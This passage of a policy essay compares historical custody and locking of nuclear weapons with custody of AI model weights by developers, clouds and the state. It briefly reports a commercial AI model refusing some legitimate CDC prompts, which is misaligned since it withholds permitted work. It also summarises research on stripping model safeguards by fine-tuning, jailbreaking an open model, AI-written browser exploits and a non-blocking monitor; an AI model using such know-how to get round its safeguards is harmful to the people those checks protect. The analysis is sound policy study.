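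For a while, the commission kept custody of the largest weapons even when they were at military bases. Eisenhower decided in August 1955 that this should apply to bombs of more than 600 kilotons, roughly 40 times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima. The commission sent a small detachment to each base. Its custodians kept the capsules in locked compartments and travelled with them, and nobody could put a capsule into a bomb unless a custodian approved and was present.

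The Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, complained about the results in April 1956. In the newest large bombs, ground crews had to place the capsule in its insertion mechanism before loading the bomb into the aircraft. If a warning forced a base to evacuate its bombers before the President released the weapons, the bombers would take off with incomplete bombs and have to land again before they could attack. Wilson also thought that the presence of a civilian employee aboard a warship, however well disguised, might reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying. A practice alert in June 1955 had already shown serious delays in authorising the release of weapons and notifying the people who held them.

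The commission let the military take over custody in stages. From June 1956 military officers could act as the commission's custodians on ships and transport aircraft, and from February 1957 they did so at every dispersed site. These officers held their own services' bombs on behalf of a civilian agency. In *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, James Ramey, who headed the staff of the congressional committee that oversaw the programme, wrote of "fictions" between the commission and the Department of Defense over who had custody.

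Eisenhower also loosened control over the emergency reserve. Under a directive of April 1956, every finished weapon the commission held would pass to the military automatically if one of several senior commanders declared a defence emergency, with no separate decision by the President. In the same period he gave advance authority to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States. Wellerstein notes that further directives in 1957 let field commanders use them in certain other situations without the President's explicit approval. For some years, therefore, commanders gained authority to use the weapons as the military gained custody of them, although the two were formally separate.

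In 1960, a revised procedure returned control of the emergency handover to the Joint Chiefs or their superiors. Their order would carry a code word that the commission had already given to its custodians, and a custodian would release weapons only to an officer who presented the code word in writing. This worked as a lock only if the custodian checked the word and could refuse anyone who had the wrong one.

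In February 1959 Eisenhower transferred custody of the large weapons at dispersed sites to the military, and by fiscal year 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission held less than 10 percent of the stockpile. The official history dates the final transfer to 1966–67. The commission continued to make warheads, as its successor does today.

### What sealing the weapons changed

In the late 1950s the laboratories began to deliver weapons with a sealed core, in which the nuclear material was permanently inside the explosive. These weapons suited uses such as air defence, where a crew might have only minutes to respond. But a civilian custodian could no longer keep the nuclear material in a separate capsule and leave the rest of the weapon with the Air Force.

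Technology did not settle the dispute. Wellerstein points out that designers could have kept the parts separable if civilian custody had been the government's main concern. By the time designers stopped making the parts separable, Presidents had been transferring capsules to the military for years, and the new designs partly reflected that decision.

Sealed weapons still could not detonate without a small removable arming plug. A guard who kept the plug had some of the power that earlier custodians had held by keeping the capsule. This became important when the United States sent weapons to bases where the aircraft and missiles belonged to other countries.

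### Weapons on other countries' aircraft

In December 1957 the United States offered to place nuclear warheads in Europe for the forces of its NATO allies. American units would keep the warheads in peacetime and release them to allied forces if war came. The Atomic Energy Act prohibited any foreign government from possessing an American atomic weapon, but it did not contain the word "custody". NATO's military headquarters defined custody as enough American control that nobody could obtain a weapon without authority except by "an act of force", but did not specify how much force.

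How well this worked depended on the weapon. For slow systems such as the Honest John, a short-range rocket, the American custodian kept the capsule or the arming plug until an authenticated order arrived. For the Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missile, Americans kept the plug and the motor igniters and controlled the firing console. Thor and Jupiter, which could reach the Soviet Union, had to be ready so quickly that officials thought it impractical to remove anything, so their warheads stayed attached. A launch required two keys, and American custody, according to the official history, "hung by the thin thread" of the one held by an American officer.

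Custody was even harder to determine for bombs on aircraft. NATO's commander had authorised some allied squadrons to keep two aircraft on 15 minutes' notice, and by the summer of 1960 allied aircraft on alert had complete American bombs aboard. Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy disagreed about when the United States lost custody of such a bomb. Representative Chet Holifield thought it lost custody when the aircraft took off. Senator Clinton Anderson thought it had only joint custody once the bomb was attached to an ally's aircraft. The Departments of State and Defense rejected both views and held that the arrangements were lawful.

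The committee felt misled as well as worried. According to Ramey, defence officials had testified in 1958 that they would keep the nuclear components apart from the aircraft or missile, and Congress had relaxed the law on sharing military nuclear technology with allies partly on that assurance. The administration argued that allied units had to be nearly as ready as American ones, or the weapons would be useless to them in a surprise attack. That is a serious reason for wanting the bombs on the aircraft, but it does little to show that an American guard beside the runway still controlled them.

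Late in 1960 Holifield led an inspection of more than fifteen nuclear weapon installations in eight countries. In February 1961 he sent the findings to the new President, John F. Kennedy. In a covering letter, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) warned of unauthorised use under a "fictional" custody system. The report's recommendations included coded locks, called permissive action links, for every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

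Kennedy also had doubts. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted further deliveries of weapons for allied forces until plans for the locks were under way. Deliveries for American forces continued. In April 1962 Kennedy allowed the allied programme to resume and told the commission and the Department of Defense to develop the locks urgently. Officials explained the decision to Holifield and his senior colleagues on 1 May, at a meeting recorded in *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962).

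### What the lock did

The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains the presidential directive on the first permissive action links and an attached memorandum of 29 May 1962 by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. For most bombs and the longer-range missiles, the commission proposed an electro-mechanical lock that had to receive a preset code. Bombs that were difficult to refit would get a combination lock over the arming-plug socket as a stopgap. The plugs for those bombs and for the short-range missiles would be kept in safes designed to destroy their contents. Wiesner had no device to offer for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that troops might carry close to the front.

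He distinguished four purposes that such a lock might serve, each harder to achieve than the one before:

1. To stop a single deranged person from setting off a weapon.
2. To meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. To prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or in battle.
4. To make a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had seized it.

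Wiesner thought existing safeguards already met the first purpose at least in part, and that the new locks would add "probably decisive" protection. He left the legal question to others. He wrote that the locks would "certainly deter" unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons, but that the available equipment could not fully achieve the fourth purpose, because someone who had captured a bomb might find a way round the lock. The remedy would be a weapon that destroyed itself when anyone tried to do so.

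Installing the lock also did not determine who would hold the code. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold it. If the American custodian at the base held it, the weapons would be exactly as ready as before. Keeping the code at a distant headquarters gives much more control than leaving it with the custodian, but the weapon then will not work unless a message gets through. Wiesner did not consider this a great extra burden, since any system of control already needed a way to transmit the order to fire.

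He gave Kennedy five options. The smallest would cost $2.9 million and cover the Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. The largest would cost $23.4 million, take until August 1964, and cover every weapon assigned to NATO, including those of American forces and of aircraft carriers in European waters.

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the largest option. His directive, National Security Action Memorandum 160, committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons already dispersed to NATO commands and all those it would send later, "for both non-U.S. and U.S. forces". He also told officials to seek extra money from Congress and schedule the installation, and he ordered urgent research into more advanced devices. An American general in Germany would therefore be under the same constraint as an Italian one. Kennedy may have included American forces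 partly out of tact towards the allies, but Wiesner's third purpose had explicitly mentioned those forces.

In March 1963 the government gave Project PAL the highest national priority (National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963). The programme did not cover the whole arsenal. That August, officials postponed a decision on locks for the Minuteman missiles until they had considered a feasibility report (Department of Defense, *Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963).

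### When custody can be divided

Dividing custody of a weapon matters only if someone else can keep a part of it, or if it has a lock that the holder cannot remove. In January 1969, for example, state National Guard units still operated more than half of the active air-defence missile sites in the continental United States. Guardsmen were not employees of the Department of Defense, so they could not legally have custody of the nuclear warheads on their Nike Hercules missiles. A federal detachment at each site controlled access to the arming plug, so the guardsmen, who had the missile, the radar and the launcher, could not cause a nuclear explosion on their own.

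Where no such part existed, custody tended to become nominal, as it did for the officers who held their own service's bombs on the commission's behalf. Even a good lock may only delay use. It can stop a crew from using a bomb right away, but a government that has seized one may have months and a laboratory to defeat the lock. The lock is most useful if the bomb's owner can get it back, which is usually possible when the bomb is on an allied airfield surrounded by American troops.

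A larger reason for caution about applying this history to companies is that the commission and the Air Force were both arms of one state. Dean was dismayed when Truman took the capsules from him in 1951, but he had no shareholders to answer to and no grounds for withholding them. The commission kept no duplicates of the bombs it gave up, and the President could settle the dispute by letter. The companies that built and ran the commission's plants were not contenders for custody.

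The NATO allies are a closer parallel to a private firm because they were independent, had their own interests, and had their own people stationed with the weapons. Congress was unwilling to rely on agreements and guards alone with the allies, and Kennedy funded hardware to lock the weapons. A government that wanted the same assurance about an AI developer would have to find a part of the model that it could hold separately or lock.

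## Deciding what has to be held when the weapon is an AI model

Custodians of nuclear weapons could hold back a capsule or an arming plug because the rest of the bomb was useless without it. An AI system also has several parts, and different organisations usually hold them. Suppose a military cyber unit uses a model to look for flaws in an adversary's software. The unit needs the model's weights, the chips and electricity to run it, software that connects it to other programs, information about the target, and people who can improve the system when it falls short.

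### What a working system needs

The developer normally has the weights. It can refuse to deliver a copy, and it can cut off service if the unit uses the model through the developer's servers. After delivery, the developer has no physical way to take the copy back. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall these "open-weight" models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control once they publish, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints.

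Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own much of the computing power used for inference and rent it to developers. A chip can be in only one place, so its owner can withhold it. Whoever runs a data centre can also shut down every model in it.

The software around a model, often called a harness, lets it run commands, read files and use programs such as a debugger. The model's developer or a defence software company such as Palantir usually writes it. A supplier can withhold its own version, but good programmers can soon write a substitute, and current models can do much of that work.

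The armed forces have most of the mission data, such as maps of an enemy's network. They can keep it from the developer, which makes it harder for the developer to act against the same targets. But attacking some targets requires no secret data. The source code of the Firefox browser, for example, is public, so anyone can search it for flaws.

Most of the people who know how to improve a model work for its developer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the research institute RAND, points out that an expert can pass on some of this know-how in a brief conversation. It judges the know-how far harder to contain than weights, which a company can at least gather in one place. The developer can forbid its staff to help a customer, and the staff can also refuse or resign. Outsiders who have only the weights lack much of this knowledge. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined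 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. Recipients can run and fine-tune such a model, but they would struggle to build its successor.

A state could probably withhold chips and mission data more reliably than anything else on this list, but only a lack of chips would stop someone else from running the model at all.

### One terabyte and six kilograms

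The size of a model's weights explains why they are so hard to keep in one place. The weights are made up of individual numbers called parameters, and a model with one trillion of them, each stored in one byte, would take up one terabyte. That parameter count is realistic. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) labels Amazon's open-weight model Ergo as having 1.1 trillion.

The imaginary model is a file of one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A fast office or data-centre link carries 10 billion bits per second, so copying the file over it would take about 13 minutes. The file would also fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

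Running the model takes more equipment. The weights have to fit in the fast memory of specialized chips called accelerators. Five accelerators with 192 gigabytes each would hold 960 gigabytes, which is slightly too little, so the model needs at least six. That leaves about 150 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would reduce the number of accelerators to three, with a small loss of quality. A server with eight accelerators costs several hundred thousand dollars, and many cloud companies rent them by the hour. Serving a million customers would take far more accelerators, but a thief may not intend to serve any customers.

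The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about six kilograms of plutonium. A thief who took that much from a store would leave it six kilograms short and could make one bomb of that design. To make a second, the thief would have to steal again or build a reactor. Accounting for nuclear material is imperfect, because some of it sticks to pipes or goes out with the waste. In the 1960s a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for roughly 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Investigators never settled where all of it went, but the shortage at least gave them a reason to look. Copying a model's weights leaves no shortage, and the only trace may be a log entry that a skilled intruder could delete.

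### Does the holder of the weights hold the weapon?

One argument for holding a model's weights is that they need no further manufacturing. A spy who stole the design of a hydrogen bomb would still need plants like Y-12 and Pantex to build one, but a spy with stolen weights could start using the model the same day on rented chips.

The safeguards would not delay the spy much either, since fine-tuning can remove them. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove most of the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Some models' safeguards can be bypassed without retraining. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and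 100 percent of the time, depending on the test, but failed against Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, published the work. Part of Claude's protection comes from separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a thief who took only the weights would not have those programs.

Developers can do better by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute filtered material relevant to biological weapons from a small model's training data, and the model then resisted extensive attempts to teach it that material. This approach is promising for models sold to the public but of little use to the cyber unit, which wants the model because it can find flaws.

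The case is even stronger because weights can be copied. A custodian who recovers a stolen file of weights has no way to know how many other copies exist, so recovery does not end the danger as it would with a lost bomb.

But weights do nothing without computers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. It compares computing power to the amount of fissile material in a bomb, since both affect how powerful the result is. If this comparison is right, the weights are only part of the weapon, and a state could control the chips while letting a company keep the weights.

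AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects both the comparison with uranium and the idea that AI is a weapon. It points out that smugglers have already taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China and that developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. This argument partly undermines its own conclusion, because the harder it is to keep chips from people, the more easily anyone with the weights can run them, and the closer the weights come to being a complete weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues have the opposite difficulty, because their plan depends on tracking chips well enough to stop a rogue group from gathering even a small number. Tracking probably works better against large operations. Six accelerators are easy to hide or rent, but they can attack only a limited number of targets at once, and a campaign against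 thousands of companies would need many more accelerators.

AI Frontiers also emphasises that most uses of AI are civilian, and that even military uses are more likely to support decisions than to fire weapons. This is a strong reason not to ban private ownership of models, but a weaker reason to oppose state custody or licensing of the few most dangerous ones. Power companies own uranium and mining companies own explosives, but governments still control who may hold them.

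Another objection is that harm requires intent and access. Someone with a model that can break into a power station's computers must still decide to do it and be able to reach them. Intent does little to distinguish weapons from other things, because a rifle needs it too. Access matters more. An attacker can reach a company's website from anywhere, but reaching an air-gapped network usually takes an insider, a tampered device or a spy. For that kind of target, a state with an intelligence service has an advantage over a developer.

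### How soon others have one too

The objection that rivals soon match any model can be tested with numbers. Raschka took the best open-weight model's score on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, then found when a publicly available closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights, first reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had achieved 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

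Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimates that open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general index. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 performs about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months before. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, against 165 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. The leading closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

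The real gaps may be somewhat larger. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, that open models are four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions they can see. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Even so, the lag is shorter than many people expected. In May 2026 Dario Amodei put China six to twelve months behind on the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), and Barry's figure is at the low end of that range.

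The Soviet Union needed four years to match the American bomb of 1945, and a bomb of that design could still destroy a city today. Other developers match an AI model within months. The model also becomes less useful as a weapon, because defenders can use equally good models to find and repair the flaws it would exploit. If a state spent a year negotiating for custody of one model, anyone might be able to download an equivalent by the time the state took custody.

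A model's weights can still be a weapon when others have similar ones, just as a man with a rifle is still armed after his neighbour buys one. But the holder no longer has a monopoly, which removes much of the reason to lock up those particular weights. Custody would therefore have to move from each leading model to the next, and the benefit each time would be a few months' head start. That can be worth having. Fasano and colleagues report that selected defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software during the head start that Mythos Preview gave them. But custody of American models would achieve less if similar ones were free to spread, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and declined to impose one.

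### When finding flaws becomes a weapon

Finding software flaws is a good test case for when a general model should count as a weapon, because attackers and defenders both use this skill. An attacker has to find a flaw, write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of it), reach the target, and do harm there. A defender also starts by finding a flaw, but reports it so the software's maker can fix it.

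Current models can do much of the attacker's work. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws, some about 40 years old, in 269 software projects. Less than half were of medium or high severity. Such a list is mainly useful for repairs until someone develops an exploit for one of the flaws.

Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, examined that next step. Firefox's developers publish a security fix in the browser's source code before the repaired version reaches users, so an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix in the meantime. GLM-5.3 did this for six releases of Firefox. In each case it produced a working exploit that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000. An attacker would still have to lure victims to a malicious page before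 the update arrived, but criminals are used to doing that.

Longer operations are harder. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, although GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

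One could therefore count a model as a weapon if a person of ordinary skill can use it to produce a working attack on a chosen target, with no other scarce ingredient. By this standard, GLM-5.3 is already a weapon against someone with an out-of-date browser, but not yet a reliable one against a well-defended organisation. Whether a model counts as a weapon depends on the target, how quickly its owner installs updates, and what people can already do without the model. A model could therefore stop being a weapon as defences improve.

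Existing export law uses a different test. Since 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 states coordinate export controls, has covered software specially designed to create or deliver tools for breaking into computers. This does not cover a general-purpose model, even one that is better at breaking into computers than the listed software. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring export licences for some unpublished model weights, depending on how much computation was used to train the model. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. A computation threshold is easy to apply, but it measures training effort, so it can miss a small model that is very good at one dangerous task.

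In cyber operations, the weapon is arguably the exploit, and the model is the factory that makes it. An exploit usually works on a particular version of a program and becomes useless after an update, but the model can then make another. Nuclear law controls the plants that make bomb material as well as the bombs. For cyber operations, a file of weights may be more like an enrichment plant than a bomb, except that it fits on a memory card. A company that holds the weights can soon produce an exploit.

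### Guarding the file

If weights are worth holding, a custodian has to stop others from copying them. The usual standard comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published through RAND in 2024. It identifies 38 ways to steal or misuse weights, according to Irregular's summary of the same name, and defines five security levels by the attacker each could resist. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops criminal syndicates and some disloyal employees, and level 5 is for a developer that is a powerful state's top target. The talk adds that researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, although companies will probably confine weights increasingly to data centres.

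In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*), which should be enough to stop criminals but not skilled hackers who work for a government. The ratings come from anonymous sources, but if they are correct, China or Russia may be able to obtain an American model without building their own or disclosing that they have it.

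Because the file is large, defenders can slow its theft by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that hold it. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to do this for its weights. In the illustration above, a limit of 10 million bits per second would stretch the theft from 13 minutes to more than nine days. The model could still send text to about 3,000 people at once, if each received about 100 words or word fragments a second. A busy public service needs more capacity than that, and the extra traffic makes a theft easier to hide. The limit also doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

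Level 5 is much harder. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), whose first revision appeared in May, starts with the measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, special hardware and an organisation able to run them. It builds on the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and calls for a developer to adopt most of what existing high-security networks require and then go further. A state custodian would have to do the same. Because the building takes years and a model is out of date in months, the state would have to build the facility before it knew which model would go there.

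Governments know more than AI companies about guarding secrets, but they also lose them. In 2016 a CIA employee copied a large part of the agency's hacking tools, between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The agency learned of the loss about a year later, when WikiLeaks began publishing the material. Its investigators wrote that if a foreign state had taken the tools and kept quiet, the CIA might still not have known. Like an AI model used as a weapon, the tools were digital, and the state held them on a network built for secrets. To guard a model better than its developers do, a state would need to watch its staff more closely than the CIA did, while still letting enough of them use the model to make it worth having.

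### Is there a capsule or a lock?

The simplest equivalent of the nuclear capsule would be a piece of the model itself. A state could keep a few of the network's many layers of weights on its own machines, so that nobody could run the rest without its help. But the missing layers might be easy to replace. In 2024 Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed up to about half the layers from some open-weight models and repaired the damage with a little fine-tuning on a single accelerator. The models did nearly as well as before on question-answering tests. Performance on harder tasks, such as writing exploits, may drop more, and a state could choose which layers to keep. Still, unlike a bomb without its capsule, a model without some of its layers may continue to work, though less well.

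Encryption looks more promising as a lock. A custodian can store the weights encrypted, so the file is useless without the key. But the chips need the unencrypted weights to run the model. In confidential computing, the chip first sends the keyholder a signed statement identifying itself and the software it is running. The keyholder checks the statement and releases the key, and the chip decrypts the weights in a protected area that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Nvidia's H100 accelerator already has such features.

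This should work well against a thief who copies the stored file remotely, but less well against someone who controls the building. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. For less than $1,000 they built a device that fits between a server's memory and its circuit board, and used it to extract the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign their statements. With those keys an attacker can make an unprotected machine look safe, and the researchers showed that this also undermined Nvidia's protections. The chip makers do not promise that their products will resist physical attacks of this kind. Kennedy's science adviser had accepted a similar limit for the first bomb locks.

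A broken encryption lock is also worse than a broken bomb lock. Defeating the lock on one bomb leaves the others locked, but someone who extracts a single unencrypted copy of the weights can duplicate it forever, even if the key is changed afterwards. A state therefore cannot lock a developer out by encrypting the weights at delivery, since the developer already had them in readable form when training ended. The encryption would have to be in place during training, on machines that somebody other than the developer controlled.

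Locks on chips avoid that problem because they do not depend on keeping the weights secret. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that chips should determine their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known places. A chip that had crossed a forbidden border, or that detected tampering, would disable its main functions. They argue that manufacturers could add this to chips such as the H100 by changing the built-in software, without redesigning the hardware. Nvidia objected in August 2025 to putting any "kill switch" in its chips, because hackers and hostile states would try to use it too. The company also has sales to protect, but the danger is real for an army whose own systems run on those chips.

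Published tests of how long such locks would survive against a determined state are hard to find. TEE.fail is a discouraging sign, since university researchers used cheap parts to defeat security features from leading manufacturers. Chip locks are also poorly suited to keeping custody of a single model. A location check can show that a chip is in Virginia, but not whether its users work for the Air Force or the developer, or which model they are running. Millions of chips without such locks are already in use, and the model in the illustration needs only six. To control who runs a particular copy, a government would have to guard the machines that hold it and decide who gets access.

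## Putting a developer's model on government machines

Government agencies mostly run AI models on company-owned machines. How much control they give up depends on who owns the machines and whether the developer can access them. Developers deliver models to the US government in four main ways.

### From the developer's servers to the state's own computer

With the developer's own service, an official uses the same website or programming interface (API) as any business customer. The developer keeps the model file in data centres that it owns or rents. It can see the queries, although a contract may limit what it stores. It can also replace the model overnight or close the account. OpenAI, for example, promised $4 million worth of access to its coding agent, Codex, for about 2,000 researchers at national laboratories and universities in *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026).

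Cloud companies also reserve some regions of their networks for government customers, with stricter rules about who may work there. The cloud company holds the model file, and the developer might see none of the queries. Amazon's documentation for its Bedrock service states that developers have no access to the accounts in which Amazon runs their models. This separation disappears when one company is both developer and cloud provider. The Department of War opened its GenAI.mil platform in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for sensitive but unclassified data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

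A classified cloud offers much the same service on a network cut off from the internet. Amazon has run one for American intelligence agencies since 2014. The developer cannot log in from its offices, but its employees can still work inside the network if they have clearances. Someone has to bring each new model onto the network on a disk or through a one-way link.

The state has the most control when it installs the model's weights on its own computers. It can then read the logs, decide when to replace the model, and switch it off. The developer can still set licence terms or refuse to supply the next version.

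| Way of delivery | Who holds the file | Who can see the queries | Who can change or stop the model | Who installs updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Customer and developer | Developer | Developer, when it chooses |
| Government cloud region | Cloud company | Customer, and others as the contract allows | Cloud company; the developer can withdraw the model | Cloud company |
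| Classified cloud | Cloud company or defence contractor | Agency and cleared staff | Cloud company and agency | Cloud company, after government tests |
| State-owned computer | The state, or the contractor that runs the site | The site's operator and the state | The site's operator and the state | The site's operator, if the developer supplies new weights |

Actual contracts vary, and some give the developer a larger role on a classified network than the table suggests.

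### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

On 30 January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI committed only to "o1 or another o-series model". It would deploy the model with Microsoft, and researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share it. For work on nuclear security, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its researchers with security clearances. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the same day that it would install the model and move Venado to a classified network.

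Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, reports that OpenAI brought in the weights of o3, a successor to o1, in May, in locked metal briefcases under armed guard. The Los Alamos scientists no longer had the plutonium once General Farrell signed for it in 1945, whereas OpenAI still had o3 after the handover and was selling the public access to it.

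Venado has 2,560 chips that each combine a processor with an Nvidia accelerator, so the laboratory could almost certainly run many copies of o3 at once from the one delivery. At first scientists used the model for many kinds of research. By late August 2025 Venado was on a classified network, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed the ageing of plutonium and protection against biological threats among the new research subjects. The move cut off several unclassified projects. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Keating he was surprised by how quickly people came to depend on the model.

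The government owns Los Alamos National Laboratory, but Triad National Security runs it, so in practice OpenAI delivered a copy of o3's weights to another contractor. This resembles the arrangement at Pantex, except that OpenAI trained o3 in facilities the state does not own and kept the original weights.

The two sides' announcements do not specify who owns the delivered copy, whether the laboratory may retrain it, or whether OpenAI can ask for it back. It is also hard to see how OpenAI could carry out its promised review of nuclear uses on a closed network, since it can presumably learn what weapons scientists ask the model only from the laboratory or from its own cleared staff.

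The copy was soon out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, three weeks before the laboratory announced that Venado was running OpenAI's "latest" reasoning model. When OpenAI described its work with the laboratories in July 2026, it mentioned Venado but did not name a newer model there. Its new commitments were mostly access to its services, including $3 million of API use for two large research projects. Providing access is a sensible way to support unclassified science, and it leaves the weights with OpenAI.

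Los Alamos is also buying two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026), each of their accelerators should have more than 12 times the AI performance of one in Venado. The first part of Mission should arrive late in 2026, with full installation of both machines in 2027 and 2028. The laboratory plans to use Mission only for classified work. Mission will be able to run much newer models if a developer agrees to deliver them.

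Each delivery also creates another place from which the model could be stolen. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that the weapons networks have no outside connection but that the computing around them is often less protected. A foreign spy who broke in to steal a company's model might seem to be after nuclear secrets, and the United States might retaliate more harshly than it would for commercial theft. CSIS thinks this could deter some intruders, but it also makes a dangerous misunderstanding more likely.

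### What Anthropic can do to Claude Gov

Anthropic makes a separate set of models, Claude Gov, for national security agencies. The Department of War has used them since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, including Palantir. In February 2026, Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

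The most detailed public account of how this works comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the department. In a March 2026 memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco found no support for this. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes it as undisputed that Anthropic only provides the model to the department or to a main contractor. After they deploy it, the company cannot reach it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask.

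A deployed copy of Claude stays the same until someone replaces it. Anthropic cannot send it small updates, as it could with ordinary software, and has to train a new model instead. Cloud companies and the department test each new model before approving it, partly by giving it prompts that imitate the work it will do and comparing its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests, though it responds to the department's feedback.

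The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block an answer or change what the model does.

Anthropic's usage policy for the department forbids mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The judge called it "a purely contractual limit", which the company has no technical means to enforce. If a military unit broke the policy, Anthropic would probably not find out unless somebody told it.

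By contrast, an agency that uses the commercial model may need the developer's help to get past the model's limits. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using ordinary Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The judge found no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious.

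Before the August ruling, Anthropic had already denied having a remote off switch. In an April 2026 filing reported by Newsday, it told a federal appeals court in Washington that it could not manipulate Claude on classified military networks. According to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*, the company also said it could not see how the military used a deployed model.

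Much of the evidence came from Anthropic's own executives, chiefly Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. But the department had access to the deployed system and a strong reason to contradict him, and it offered no evidence that the company could interfere. It even relied on his description of its own testing. This makes the finding much more credible than a company's unsupported assurance. The finding covers only Anthropic, however, and a cloud company's administrators can presumably stop any model that runs on their machines.

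Claude Gov therefore has no equivalent of the switch in Torenberg's story, which let the bomb's maker decide where it would work. Anthropic influences the model earlier, through training. Because of that training, even a copy on a closed network may refuse some requests without anyone at the company monitoring it.

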